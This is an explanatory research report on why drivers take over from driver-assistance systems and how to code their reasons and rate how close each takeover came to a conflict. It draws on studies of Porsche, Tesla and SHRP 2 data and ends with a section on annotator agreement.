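Recordings show little evidence of a driver's wish for a different speed or a passenger's unease, so some researchers ask drivers why they took over. Schwager and colleagues did so because earlier attempts to infer reasons from vehicle data had given ambiguous results. Researchers can ask right after each takeover, in an interview about the driver's experience in general, or in a survey with fixed statements, and counts of reasons mean something different under each method.

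| Method | When the driver answers | What one count stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Voice note | Shortly after the event | One intervention |
| Interview | Later, from memory | One mention of a reason |
| Survey | Later, from memory, with fixed statements | One driver who agrees |

### A voice note after each intervention

Schwager and colleagues lent Porsche employees test cars for a week of commuting in south-western Germany. The cars had a Level 1 function that extends ordinary ACC by using a map to adjust to speed limits and slow for bends, turns and roundabouts. The team kept the data from 17 of the 26 participants and dropped the rest because of problems such as poor annotations and faulty data loggers.

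The team asked participants to use the function as much as possible but to take over whenever they felt the need. After each intervention, they handed control back and recorded a note on a smartphone mounted in the car. Each note had four parts:

1. **Driver input:** the accelerator, the brake or the control lever.
2. **Situation:** for example a bend, a roundabout or a straight road.
3. **Reason:** usually traffic, wrong input data or personal preference.
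4. **Desired behaviour:** for a preference, what the driver wanted instead, such as a later deceleration.

For the driver who found the car too slow in a bend and briefly pressed the accelerator, the labels are "gas pedal", "curve", "personal preference" and "higher speed wanted". A reviewer could have identified the first two from the signals and the map, and might have guessed the last two.

A driver's reason for taking over is harder to guess when the pedal input doesn't clearly show what the driver wanted. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio et al., 2026) describes a driver from the same commuting study who pressed the accelerator four times while the function slowed for two successive speed limits. A reviewer would conclude from the signals that the driver wanted to go faster, but the driver said they wanted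 the car to slow down later and more smoothly.

Some notes were missing or incomplete. For these events, the researchers inferred the reason from the vehicle signals if it seemed obvious and otherwise wrote "unknown" (93 events). The paper doesn't report how many of the published reasons were inferred this way. It would be better to record the source of each label beside it.

### The reasons for 3,335 interventions

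The 17 drivers covered 4,334 km (about 2,700 miles) and intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. Drivers with long commutes dominate the pooled total, so the team also calculated the shares for each driver and averaged them. For example, if one driver intervenes 300 times, 80 percent of them for preference, and another 100 times, 40 percent for preference, the pooled share is 70 percent but the average of the two drivers' shares is 60 percent.

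| Reason | All interventions pooled | Drivers weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 57.8% | 53.7% |
| Traffic the system cannot handle | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| Wrong map, traffic-sign or sensor input | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.5% | 6.0% |

With equal weights, changes of speed on straight roads account for 25.6 percent of all interventions, and changes in or before bends, turns and roundabouts for another 14.4 percent. About 10 percent concern when to speed up or slow down for a new speed limit, because the function does not accelerate until the sign and some drivers accelerate earlier. Only about 1 percent concern how the car followed other vehicles, although the team did not analyse changes to the following-distance setting.

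In nearly half of the traffic interventions, drivers braked at a give-way junction, and in a quarter they braked at a red light. In another 11 percent, drivers switched the function back on after a long stop, which isn't a takeover. The wrong-input group includes vehicles that the sensors missed and parked cars that the function wrongly classified as traffic ahead. An analyst can use this group to roughly estimate the rate of system errors.

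These shares describe interventions, which include changes of set speed and brief overrides with the accelerator, so a study of logged disengagements would find different shares. Drivers used the lever for 73 percent of the speed changes on straight roads, or about 710 of the 3,335 interventions. Without those, the share attributed to preference falls from 57.8 to about 46 percent of the pooled interventions. Leaving out the accelerator presses would reduce it further and remove the driver in the bend from the data.

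### Differences between drivers and the link with satisfaction

Preferences varied widely among the 17 drivers. Two never set a speed above the legal limit, and only three ever used the lever to set one below it. Six drivers accounted for more than 80 percent of the cases in which a driver delayed the car's slowing for a lower limit. Changing the function to suit those six would probably annoy most of the others. Some of the variation comes from the roads, since drivers can't intervene in sharp bends if their commutes have none.

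Schwager and colleagues' 2026 paper summarises further analysis of the data, which showed that drivers intervened consistently at particular places but not at every similar place. This gives an annotator some evidence of preference even without a voice note. If a driver presses the accelerator in the same bend on most days, whatever the traffic, preference is the likely reason.

Drivers who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied. The rank correlation between interventions per minute and general satisfaction was −0.60 (p = 0.011). It was −0.53 (p = 0.029) for interventions within the function's design domain and −0.32 (p = 0.22) for those outside it. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers are more forgiving in situations the function was never meant to handle. That is plausible, but with 17 drivers the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.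 The direction of the effect is also unclear, since drivers who dislike the function may be quicker to correct it.

The 2026 study is better evidence on that point because it changed the function. Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a simulated rural road, first with the ordinary function and then with a version that adjusted its speeds toward each driver's corrections after every drive. Mean satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time with a pedal intervention fell from 22 to 12 percent. Because everyone drove the ordinary version first, practice may explain part of the change. The adaptive version learned from accidental interventions too, and drivers found this irritating to undo. On the commutes, 77 interventions (2.3 percent) were accidental.

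### How far the commuting results carry

The participants worked for the company that made the cars and already knew the function and the route. The team wanted this because new users and drivers on unfamiliar roads had been more cautious in earlier tests. New owners would therefore probably make fewer corrections for preference than the participants did. The instruction to avoid long manual stretches may have increased traffic interventions by keeping the function on in towns, where some drivers would normally switch it off.

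Drivers did the steering, so the study has no reasons related to lane position, faint lane lines or steering in bends. Only 14 percent of the distance was on motorways, where many Level 2 systems are mostly used. The shares can't be applied to Level 2 systems, but the four-part note can still be used to record why drivers take over from them.

A driver who must explain every intervention, at a rate of one every 1.7 minutes, may also stop taking over for small annoyances. Drivers who tire of explaining may give meaningless answers. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2026), an update in late April 2026 put a menu on the screen after each takeover from Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's Level 2 system for city streets and highways. The menu stayed until the driver chose "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical"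 or recorded a voice note. Several drivers told Electrek's writer that they tapped an option at random to clear it, and a double tap on the microphone button sent an empty note.

Even careful answers could mislead. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) gives a first-hand example of a driver usually choosing "Preference" after taking over to back into a parking space, a planned manoeuvre that had nothing to do with how the car was driving. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners had been entering "Critical" for everything by the time Tesla removed the menu with version 15 in November 2026. An analyst who took those entries at face value would greatly overcount dangerous takeovers. Researchers who use a menu should include "no particular reason" and let the driver ignore the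 question, since a missing answer does less damage than a false one.

### Interviews with Tesla users

Interviews can bring out reasons that a menu would not list. Nordhoff asked 103 Tesla users whether and why they disengaged Autopilot and FSD Beta, an earlier version of FSD, and when the systems disengaged themselves. In the framework built from their answers, the driver and the automation are two agents, and either can end assistance because of its own state, the other's behaviour or the surroundings. The table regroups the framework's five main categories by where the reason lies.

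| Where the reason lies | When the driver ends assistance | When the system ends assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Enjoyment of manual driving, frustration, being in a hurry | Failure to supervise, driving above the system's speed limit |
| Other people | An uneasy passenger, fear of angering other drivers | None listed |
| System | Expected failure, erratic steering, a wrong route | Exits without a known reason, false alarms about attention |
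| Surroundings | Heavy traffic, sharp bends, junctions | Snow on the cameras, missing lane markings |

Recordings miss the second row most completely. One respondent thought of switching off FSD Beta on seeing a woman with a dog at a corner, for fear that the car would make an embarrassing turn in front of her. A reviewer watching the video would see a pedestrian near the road and probably code a takeover there as a safety precaution.

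In the framework, what happens after a driver re-engages the system also affects later decisions to disengage. After one car braked suddenly from about 80 to 40 mph on an interstate in perfect weather, its driver stopped using the system for about a month. The log for that month would contain no takeovers, and an analyst who didn't check the engaged miles could mistake this for an improvement.

In the earlier version of the framework, Nordhoff and De Winter separated lasting driver states from passing ones. A lasting preference for manual driving should appear as a habit across many drives, while embarrassment or stress may explain a single takeover. The distinction is useful to annotators, but the paper lists fatigue as a lasting state, which is a poor fit.

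Some of the interview answers explain why drivers left the system off, not why they disengaged it. One respondent, quoted under "fatigue", did not use FSD Beta on a trip because of tiredness, and another did not think a short drive to buy lunch was worth switching it on. An annotator working from a list of disengagements will not see these cases.

### Why interviews cannot give frequencies

Nordhoff published a count of mentions for each subcategory, using a program that searched the transcripts for pairs of keywords within ten words of each other. The program evidently missed some mentions, because it found only two of embarrassment and two of unfamiliar roads, although a subcategory had to come from at least five respondents. It found 186 mentions of other turning situations, but a talkative respondent could add several to any total. The counts don't measure how many times anyone took over.

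The other obstacle is that a driver who intervenes every couple of minutes can't recall each occasion weeks later and will remember the alarming ones best. Speed changes on straight roads were the most common intervention on the Porsche commutes, but Nordhoff's framework has no subcategory for them. Differences between the systems may partly explain this, since a Tesla driver can also change the set speed without ending assistance.

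Nordhoff acknowledges that respondents may also be wrong about why they took over. One took over during a turn because the car seemed about to fail, but the passenger thought it would have made the turn. An interview can show that a driver expected a failure, but not whether one would have happened. The sample was also unusual. Nordhoff recruited respondents through online Tesla communities, and 91 percent were men and 30 percent were engineers.

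### What 76 percent means in a survey

Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) surveyed users of Level 2 cars between November 2020 and January 2021 for *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* They advertised the questionnaire at Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, in online forums and among employees of Toyota Motor Europe. After removing unsuitable responses, they had 628 respondents. Each rated six statements about when they disengage the system, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

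In a survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, 76 percent of drivers agreed that they disengage the driver-assistance system when they don't trust it, and 68 percent when driving is fun. Fewer agreed that they do so when bored (26 percent) or sleepy (22 percent). The paper calls lack of trust the number one reason for driver-initiated disengagements, but its data support a narrower claim because the percentages count drivers, not takeovers. A driver who distrusts the system once a year can give the same answer as one who distrusts it on every trip.

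The list of statements also limits the result. The other two statements were that the system is unnecessary and that it is distracting or confusing. None of the three mentioned an exit, a red light or a wish for a different speed, so the most common reasons in the recordings and voice notes could not come first. "I do not trust it" is broad enough to cover both a driver who knows the car won't stop for a red light and one who has a vague feeling about a lorry.

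The answer about sleepiness is more informative because it concerns takeovers that don't happen. Sixty-two percent of respondents disagreed that they switch the system off when they become sleepy. A study of disengagements alone would miss those drivers when their supervision is weakest.

### A codebook for recordings and reports

For driver-initiated events, an annotator can combine both kinds of evidence in one short list of codes. The codes apply to both the field for why assistance had to end and the field for why it ended when it did.

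| Code | What the recording should show | What the driver can add |
|---|---|---|
| Planned manoeuvre | An exit, turn or lane change soon afterwards | The manoeuvre intended, if the recording ends too early |
| Outside the design domain | A red light, give-way line or other condition that the manual excludes | Whether the driver knew of the limit |
| Another road user | A cut-in, a slowing vehicle or a pedestrian | Which road user mattered |
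| System error | A missed vehicle, a wrong speed limit or a lost steering command | Where to look for the error |
| Expected failure | Nothing conclusive | A belief that the system would not cope |
| Preference | Normal operation; ideally the same correction at the same place on several drives | The behaviour wanted instead |
| Driver or passenger state | Seldom anything | Enjoyment, tiredness, embarrassment, a worried passenger |
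| Accidental | An input with no apparent purpose | That the input was a mistake |
| Unknown | Too little to support another code | No usable answer |

The annotator notes beside each code whether it rests on the recording, the driver's report or both. Only reports from the same drive should count as evidence about a single event. Interviews and surveys are better used before coding starts, to find reasons missing from the list.

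When the two kinds of evidence conflict, the annotator should use the recording to decide what happened and the driver's account to decide what the driver wanted. Suppose a driver says that the car had not seen a lorry, but the log shows that the ACC was tracking the lorry and already braking for it. The annotator should code this as "expected failure", because the driver acted on a mistaken belief about the car. If a driver brakes for a red light in a car that ignores lights and says "I like to brake early", the annotator needs both fields, because the light made it necessary to end assistance and the driver's preference determined when it ended.

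Some drivers' reports can't be reconciled with the recording. If a driver says they took over for an exit but the recording shows the car staying on the motorway for the next ten minutes, the driver may have changed plans or misremembered. The annotator should code "unknown", mark the conflict and keep the driver's words. If the clip ends ten seconds after the switch-off, it is too short to justify rejecting the same claim.

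The initiator code always comes from the recording. If a driver says the system ended assistance but the signals show that the driver accidentally nudged the wheel, the event stays driver-initiated, with the reason "accidental". The driver's mistaken account is worth keeping, because designers can learn from it that the car did not make clear why assistance ended.

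## Rating how close a takeover came to a conflict

After coding who ended assistance and why, the annotator rates how close the car came to a conflict. Two takeovers can both be coded as driver-initiated and prompted by a slowing vehicle, yet differ greatly in danger if one driver had five seconds to spare and the other had half a second. The annotator calculates this margin from the vehicle signals, then uses the video to judge whether the event was a near-crash.

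### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | Gap ÷ closing speed | Seconds until contact if neither vehicle changes speed |
| Required deceleration | Closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) | The steady braking that would just avoid contact |
| Time to line crossing | Distance to the lane line ÷ sideways speed | Seconds until the car drifts over the line |
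| Peak braking | Largest deceleration in a fixed window | How hard the car slowed |
| Jerk | Change in acceleration ÷ time taken | How suddenly the car slowed |

Time to collision, required deceleration and time to line crossing describe the situation, while peak braking and jerk describe the driver's response, which may be stronger or weaker than the situation required.

A driver who takes half a second to reach 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) of braking produces a jerk of 8 m/s³, and one who takes two seconds produces 2 m/s³. Because jerk depends on small differences between neighbouring readings, noise in the acceleration signal can inflate it. Wang and Zhou smooth the signal over 0.2 seconds before calculating jerk.

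Calculations of time to line crossing should account for the car's width. Wang and Zhou take half the lane width, subtract the car's distance from the lane center, and divide by the sideways speed. For a car that is 0.6 metres off center in a lane 3.6 metres wide and drifting outward at 0.4 metres per second, the formula gives 3 seconds. But if the recorded position is that of the car's center and the car is 1.8 metres wide, its wheels reach the line after 0.75 seconds. A researcher who screens for values below 1 second without subtracting half the car's width will mostly find drifting cars that are already partly in the next lane.

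### One approach, worked through

A car with assistance on is travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind a lead vehicle travelling at 22 m/s. The closing speed is 8 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 40 ÷ 8 = 5 seconds. The required deceleration is 8² ÷ (2 × 40) = 0.8 m/s², which is very gentle. The table shows what happens if neither vehicle changes speed.

| Seconds without braking | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration | TTC rises only above |
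|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m | 5 s | 0.8 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| 1 | 32 m | 4 s | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| 2 | 24 m | 3 s | 1.3 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3 | 16 m | 2 s | 2.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 4 | 8 m | 1 s | 4.0 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |

Time to collision (TTC) falls steadily, by one second each second, while required deceleration hardly changes at first and then climbs steeply. Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at the same TTC, a car that is closing faster must brake harder. At a TTC of 2 seconds, a car closing at 8 metres per second needs 2 m/s² of braking, and a car closing at 20 metres per second needs 5 m/s². An annotator should therefore record both measures.

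The last column of the table comes from an equation that Wang and Zhou derive for a car that is still closing on the same lead:

rate of change of TTC = −1 + (gap × relative deceleration) ÷ closing speed²

If neither vehicle brakes, time to collision (TTC) falls by one second each second. TTC rises only when relative deceleration, which is how much harder the car is braking than the lead vehicle, exceeds closing speed² ÷ gap. At a closing speed of 8 m/s and a gap of 40 metres, that threshold is 64 ÷ 40 = 1.6 m/s².

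The threshold is always twice the required deceleration, so a driver can brake hard enough to avoid a collision while TTC is still falling. If the driver in the example brakes steadily at 1.2 m/s², the gap stops shrinking after 6.7 seconds, with about 13 metres left. But TTC falls from 5 to 4.7 seconds over the first two seconds of braking before it rises. An annotator who sees only the falling TTC could wrongly conclude that the driver had not yet responded.

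Required deceleration also understates the danger when the lead car is braking. If the lead in the example is slowing at 2 m/s², the car behind must brake at 2.8 m/s² instead of 0.8, and at more than 3.6 m/s² for TTC to start rising immediately. In heavy traffic, the annotator should add the lead's deceleration to the calculated value wherever the recording includes it.

### What counts as a near-crash

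No single measure decides whether an event was a near-crash. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, give the definition that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute uses for naturalistic data. It comes from the institute's coding manual, the *Researcher Dictionary for Video Reduction Data* (2015). An event must meet four conditions:

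1. **No crash.** The vehicle touches nothing, including a curb, and no tyre leaves the road by accident.
2. **No premeditation.** Nobody planned the manoeuvre that caused the conflict, unless it led to a conflict they did not expect, such as a deliberate lane change into the path of an unseen car.
3. **Evasion required.** Someone had to brake, steer or accelerate to avoid a crash.
4. **Rapidity required.** The manoeuvre had to be quick. The time from the start of the reaction to the potential impact is often 2 seconds or less, though this is not a strict limit.

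The third and fourth conditions concern what the situation required, regardless of what the driver did. The approach in the worked example, with five seconds left and a required deceleration of 0.8 m/s², isn't a near-crash even if the driver brakes hard.

The cut-in from the invented drive at the start of this report is less clear. Its TTC was 2 seconds, which meets the time guideline, but its required deceleration was only 1.5 m/s², so moderate braking would have been enough unless the other car was also slowing. The event seems to fit the "crash-relevant" category in the 2018 vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers events that need more than a normal manoeuvre but not an urgent one.

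ISO's approach also defines "near" by comparing the deceleration a driver needs with the maximum the vehicle can achieve. A crash becomes unavoidable once the driver needs more than that maximum. One study that McClafferty and Walker review assumes 8 m/s² for emergency braking. At that limit, the driver in the worked example could wait to brake until the gap was 4 metres, when contact would otherwise be half a second away. Allowing for reaction time, the driver would have to act earlier.

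McClafferty and Walker sort near-crashes into four levels of severity based on the road users' closing speed and minimum time to collision (TTC).

| Level | Approach speed of at least | And at least one of these |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 30 mph | Approach speed of 50 mph or more; TTC of 0.5 s or less |
| High | 15 mph | Approach speed of 35 mph or more; TTC of 1.0 s or less |
| Moderate | No minimum | Approach speed of 15 mph or more; TTC of 1.5 s or less |
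| Lower | No minimum | Any other near-crash |

Raters can also move an event to a higher level if one party is especially vulnerable, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. The levels include speed because they reflect how bad the crash would have been as well as how close it came to happening.

Researchers should apply these levels only to events that have already qualified as near-crashes. The approach in the worked example has a closing speed of 8 metres per second (18 mph), so an annotator who applied the table to every takeover would rate it "moderate" on speed alone.

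The protocol also needs some corrections before a new team adopts it. It converts 30 mph to 12 metres per second instead of 13.4. Its list of training examples gives a critical rating to a rear-end event with an approach speed of about 32 mph and a TTC of 0.86 seconds. Under the written criteria, that event should be rated only high, and the accompanying note mentions no special vulnerability.

### How far near-crashes can stand in for crashes

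Near-crashes are useful because they are roughly 10 to 15 times as frequent as crashes, according to a report published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) tested how well they substitute for crashes, using severity ratings of 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2, a US naturalistic driving study with more than 3,100 drivers. It concludes that near-crashes can inform safety models for high- and moderate-severity events, but leaves the most extreme crashes for future work.

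One reason for caution is that the mix of conflict types can differ between near-crashes and severe crashes. *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment* (2025) argues that adding up near-crashes across different scenarios can substantially misestimate a system's effect on severe crashes. Conference slides by NHTSA (2026) report 157 crashes and near-crashes from a naturalistic study of cars capable of Level 2. Of these, 40.8 percent were conflicts in which the car ran up behind another vehicle, and 6.4 percent were lane or road departures. In the fatal crashes that the slides tabulate, the shares were 2.5 and 56.7 percent, respectively.

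A study that rates takeovers only by time to collision (TTC) will concentrate on the conflicts that are least often fatal. When a car drifts toward the edge of an empty motorway, there is no vehicle ahead from which to calculate a TTC. Time to line crossing is harder to calculate but deserves equal attention, and researchers should report rear-end and lane-departure conflicts separately.

### Screening by number, then by eye

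Watching every recording takes too long, so researchers usually have a program screen for possible events and then review those on video. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports that a dozen such screens of 5.5 million trips, followed by manual checks, identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. A screen based on how hard the car slowed produced the highest share of genuine events.

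Wang and Zhou applied the same two stages to the takeover clips in ADAS-TO. They started from 5,781 takeovers at more than 3 metres per second and selected those that met at least one of nine criteria.

| Criterion | Seconds relative to switch-off | Threshold | Events with a usable signal | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | 0 to 5 | Below 2 s | 3,662 | 142 |
| Largest fall in TTC within 1 s | 0 to 5 | Above about 20.5 s | 2,655 | 54 |
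| Braking | 0 to 3 | Above 5 m/s² | 5,781 | 85 |
| Jerk | 0 to 2 | Above about 9.4 m/s³ | 5,781 | 116 |
| Combined forward and sideways acceleration | 0 to 5 | Above half of gravity | 5,526 | 148 |
| Time to line crossing | 0 to 5 | Below 1 s | 3,820 | 151 |
| Distance from lane center | −3 to 3 | Above 0.85 m | 4,014 | 253 |
| Change in turning rate | 0 to 2 | Top 2% | 5,521 | 111 |
| Speed of steering-wheel movement | 0 to 3 | Above about 81° per second | 5,781 | 116 |

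Some of these thresholds have a meaning outside the dataset, such as a TTC of 2 seconds. Others, including those for jerk and steering speed, are each set to select the most extreme 2 percent of events. They would select about 2 percent even if every driver was calm, so the number selected doesn't show how many takeovers were dangerous.

The criterion for a fall in TTC can select harmless events. Suppose the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed rises from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second within a second. TTC falls from 80 to 50 seconds, a drop well over the threshold, although the car is still closing slowly. A researcher could avoid this by applying the criterion only when TTC ends up below, say, 5 seconds.

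Screening can also miss conflicts when signals are missing. Only 3,662 of the 5,781 events had a usable time to collision (TTC). Many of the others probably had no vehicle ahead, but the recorder can also fail to detect a vehicle that is plainly visible on the video. Reviewers see such an event only if the driver braked or steered sharply enough to meet another criterion. A team can estimate how many conflicts the screening misses by reviewing a random sample of the clips it did not select.

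Of the 749 cases that reviewers labelled, 43.1 percent involved rapid closing on the vehicle ahead and 10.9 percent involved a sudden cut-in. These shares depend on the screening, so they don't measure how common each context is among takeovers.

If 100 takeovers followed cut-ins and 100 followed rapid closing, and 20 of the first group and 80 of the second met a criterion, rapid closing would look four times as common as cut-ins among the selected cases. The shares also depend on the choice of criteria. Distance from lane center selected more events than any other criterion, so a stricter limit there would probably remove mostly steering cases and raise the share for rapid closing, even if no one drove differently. Cut-ins that the system handled without the driver stepping in do not appear, because every case ended in a disengagement.

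Not all of the 749 cases were near-crashes. Among those with rapid closing, the median of the minimum TTC after the takeover was 2.5 seconds, and 40 percent fell below 2 seconds. Median peak braking was 3.3 m/s², and 17 percent exceeded 5 m/s². The reviewers labelled the circumstances of each takeover, not whether someone had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre. To count near-crashes, a researcher would have to apply the four conditions to each case.

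### Where to place the rating window

An annotator also has to decide which seconds to rate. The closest approach usually comes after the logged disengagement, so rating only that moment would usually miss it. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the lead vehicle when assistance disengaged. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum TTC was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The share was 78.4 percent in the 994 events in which the same lead vehicle stayed in view throughout.

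A car closing on its lead at a steady speed has a lower TTC every second, so its minimum TTC will be lower after disengagement than before unless the driver or the lead vehicle reverses the trend almost at once. The 78.5 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that drivers made matters worse. It would include the driver in the worked approach, who brakes steadily at 1.2 m/s². Most of these events weren't dangerous either. Across all takeovers with a valid closing lead, the median minimum TTC fell from 12.8 seconds before disengagement to 8.7 seconds after it.

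In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision (TTC) was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement. This is the lowest point on the average of all the TTC curves, not the average time at which individual events reached their minimum. Some events will have reached it much later, and an annotator who checks TTC only at 1.2 seconds would miss those minimums.

Wang and Zhou also consider a conflict resolved when TTC has returned to its pre-takeover level, or the car has stopped closing, for at least a second. They estimate that the median time to resolution across the 2,031 events was 2.1 seconds, and that 75.5 percent were resolved within five seconds.

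That second estimate depends heavily on events whose outcomes are unknown. The conflict resolved within five seconds in 1,021 events and was still unresolved at five seconds in 204. In another 772 the recorder lost track of the lead, and in 34 the driver switched assistance back on. The statistical method assumes that these 806 events would have resolved at the same pace as those that remained under observation. If none of them had resolved within five seconds, the share would be 50 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 90 percent. When the recorder lost track of the lead, the lead might have turned off, which ends the conflict, or it might still have been there.

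These results support three rules for the rating window:

- **Start at the driver's first input.** Record TTC and required deceleration at that moment, because they describe the situation to which the driver responded. If the driver made no input, start at the switch-off.
- **Continue until the closing has stopped for a second.** Record the minimum TTC and peak braking over the whole stretch. Stop earlier if assistance comes back on or the recording ends.
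- **Mark incomplete events.** If the recorder loses the lead, check the video to see whether the vehicle left the lane. If the video doesn't settle it, the recorded minimum may be higher than the true one.

A window that ends at the disengagement would have missed the lowest time to collision in almost four-fifths of the 2,031 events. But a very long window may include an unrelated conflict, such as a queue at the end of the exit ramp.

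### Late drivers and cautious drivers

Hard braking has more than one explanation, even with a good window. Suppose two drivers face the worked approach and both brake at 4 m/s², one immediately and the other after three seconds.

| Driver | Gap at first braking | TTC at first braking | Required deceleration | Peak braking | Gap left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 m | 5 s | 0.8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 32 m |
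| Late | 16 m | 2 s | 2.0 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m |

A study that rates takeovers by peak braking would give both drivers the same score. The cautious driver braked five times as hard as necessary and was never close to the lead vehicle, while the late driver braked twice as hard as necessary and came much closer. TTC and required deceleration at the first braking distinguish the two drivers, so the annotator should record them.

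Peak braking can also understate danger. McClafferty and Walker describe urgent events in which a driver braked just enough, or too little, and conclude that the size of an evasive manoeuvre predicts urgency poorly. They tell raters to estimate speeds and times rather than rely on how alarmed the driver seems.

In Wang and Zhou's data, drivers braked harder when they were closing faster (a rank correlation of 0.61) and when TTC at the takeover was shorter (−0.50), so peak braking is a reasonable screen for finding candidates. But observed braking generally exceeded the required deceleration, so an annotator can't infer from hard braking that it was necessary.

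The timing of the driver's braking seems to matter more. According to a summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia of its research on SHRP 2, one difference between near-crashes and crashes was that drivers in near-crashes began braking at a longer time to collision (TTC).

The measures don't show why a driver took over late. The driver may have been looking at a phone, or may have been watching the lead vehicle closely and expecting the ACC to brake. The minimum TTC can be the same in both cases. The rating describes the combined result of the driver's and the system's behavior, so an analyst who wants to blame either one needs the reason code and, ideally, video of the driver's face.

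### What the system would have done

The more basic difficulty is that nobody observes what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The cautious driver's takeover rates as harmless even if the ACC was about to hit the lead vehicle, and the late driver's rates as more serious even if the ACC was about to brake smoothly. The rating is therefore weak evidence of whether the system was handling the situation.

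Replay simulation gives a partial answer. The researcher puts the recorded situation into a computer model, removes the driver's intervention and lets a model of the assistance carry on. It takes four steps:

1. Start from the recorded speeds and gap just before the driver's first input.
2. Move the lead exactly as it moved in the recording.
3. Let the model of the assistance control the car for the next several seconds.
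4. Calculate the minimum TTC and the smallest gap, and compare them with what the driver achieved.

The result depends strongly on the model in the third step, including the delay it assumes before the ACC brakes. Suppose the ACC in the worked approach would have braked at 2 m/s², which needs 16 metres to remove a closing speed of 8 metres per second. If it had started braking after one second, it would have left a gap of 16 metres. Starting after two seconds would have left 8 metres, and after three the cars would have touched.

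Some evidence suggests that such models can be accurate over a few seconds. Wang and Zhou tested their model on 822 takeovers by drivers whose data they had not used to fit it. When the model was given the lead vehicle's recorded motion, its median error in the gap was 0.35 metres after one second and 1.34 metres after five. When it also had to predict the lead vehicle's motion, the five-second error rose to 1.84 metres. Two standard car-following models did about as well or slightly worse.

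But that model describes how people brake after a takeover. To simulate the assistance, a researcher needs a model of each maker's ACC, and manufacturers don't normally publish their controllers. The researcher could fit one to periods when the same car followed traffic without driver input. Even a model that fits ordinary following well could mislead, because drivers are more likely to take over when the system behaves unusually. The simulation would then replace the unusual behaviour that prompted the takeover with normal behaviour and make the system look safer than it was.

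The replay is also uncertain because the car may not have detected the vehicle ahead, which is sometimes missing from the logged data but visible on the video. Researchers who add that vehicle's position to the model are assuming that the car had detected it, but if they leave it out, the simulated car drives into it. A replay that omits automatic emergency braking could also show a collision that the braking might have prevented.

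A replay should cover a range of delays, both with and without detection of the lead vehicle. If every version ends safely, the takeover was probably unnecessary for safety. If every version ends in a collision, the driver probably prevented one. Many events will have mixed results, and the annotator should record these as unresolved. The replay result should have its own field, separate from the near-crash rating of what happened, because it only estimates what might have happened.

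### The thirty seconds before a crash

When a takeover ends in a crash, the researcher must decide whether to count the assistance as on. In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts a Level 2 system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts, even if the car rejected it.

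According to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA issued this version on April 24, 2025, and it took effect on June 16, 2025. The reporting duty lasts three years from the issue date. A May 2026 Federal Register notice still describes the window as 30 seconds or less before the crash.

Companies must report a Level 2 car's crash within the window only if it also involves a death, a person taken to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If a crash only leads to a vehicle being towed away, companies must report it within five days for a car with an automated driving system of Level 3 or above, but not for a Level 2 car. Counts from this source therefore leave out most minor crashes.

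At 30 metres per second, a car travels 900 metres in 30 seconds. A driver could brake for an exit, drive up the ramp by hand and hit another car at the junction 25 seconds later, and the system would still count as engaged. A window this long is useful to a regulator looking for defects, because a crash stays in the data even if the system switched itself off, or the driver braked, just before impact. In a study of takeovers, though, it would attribute to assistance some crashes in which the driver had been fully in control for some time.

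The federal window also differs from those researchers use to rate conflicts. Suppose a study finds three conflicts, at 2, 12 and 25 seconds after the disengagement. The federal window would include all three, but a five-second window would include only the first, as would an ADAS-TO clip, which ends ten seconds after the disengagement. Dividing the number of conflicts in a five-second window by the number of crashes in a 30-second window would give a ratio with no clear meaning. A researcher with continuous recordings should therefore note the time from the disengagement to each conflict or crash, so that later analysts can apply whichever window they need.

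## Checking that annotators agree

The codes for initiator, reason and closeness to conflict all depend partly on judgement, so two careful annotators can code the same clip differently. Researchers measure how often this happens with blind double coding, in which a second annotator labels a sample of the events without seeing the first annotator's labels, and the team compares the two sets. The second annotator works blind because someone who can see an earlier label will probably accept it in doubtful cases, which are the ones the team most needs to find.

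The simplest result is the share of events that got the same label both times, but this can be high by luck. If two annotators each label 90 percent of events "driver" and 10 percent "system", and both choose at random, they will still agree on 82 percent of events (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate chance agreement, the researcher multiplies the two annotators' shares for each label and adds the products, as in the example. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

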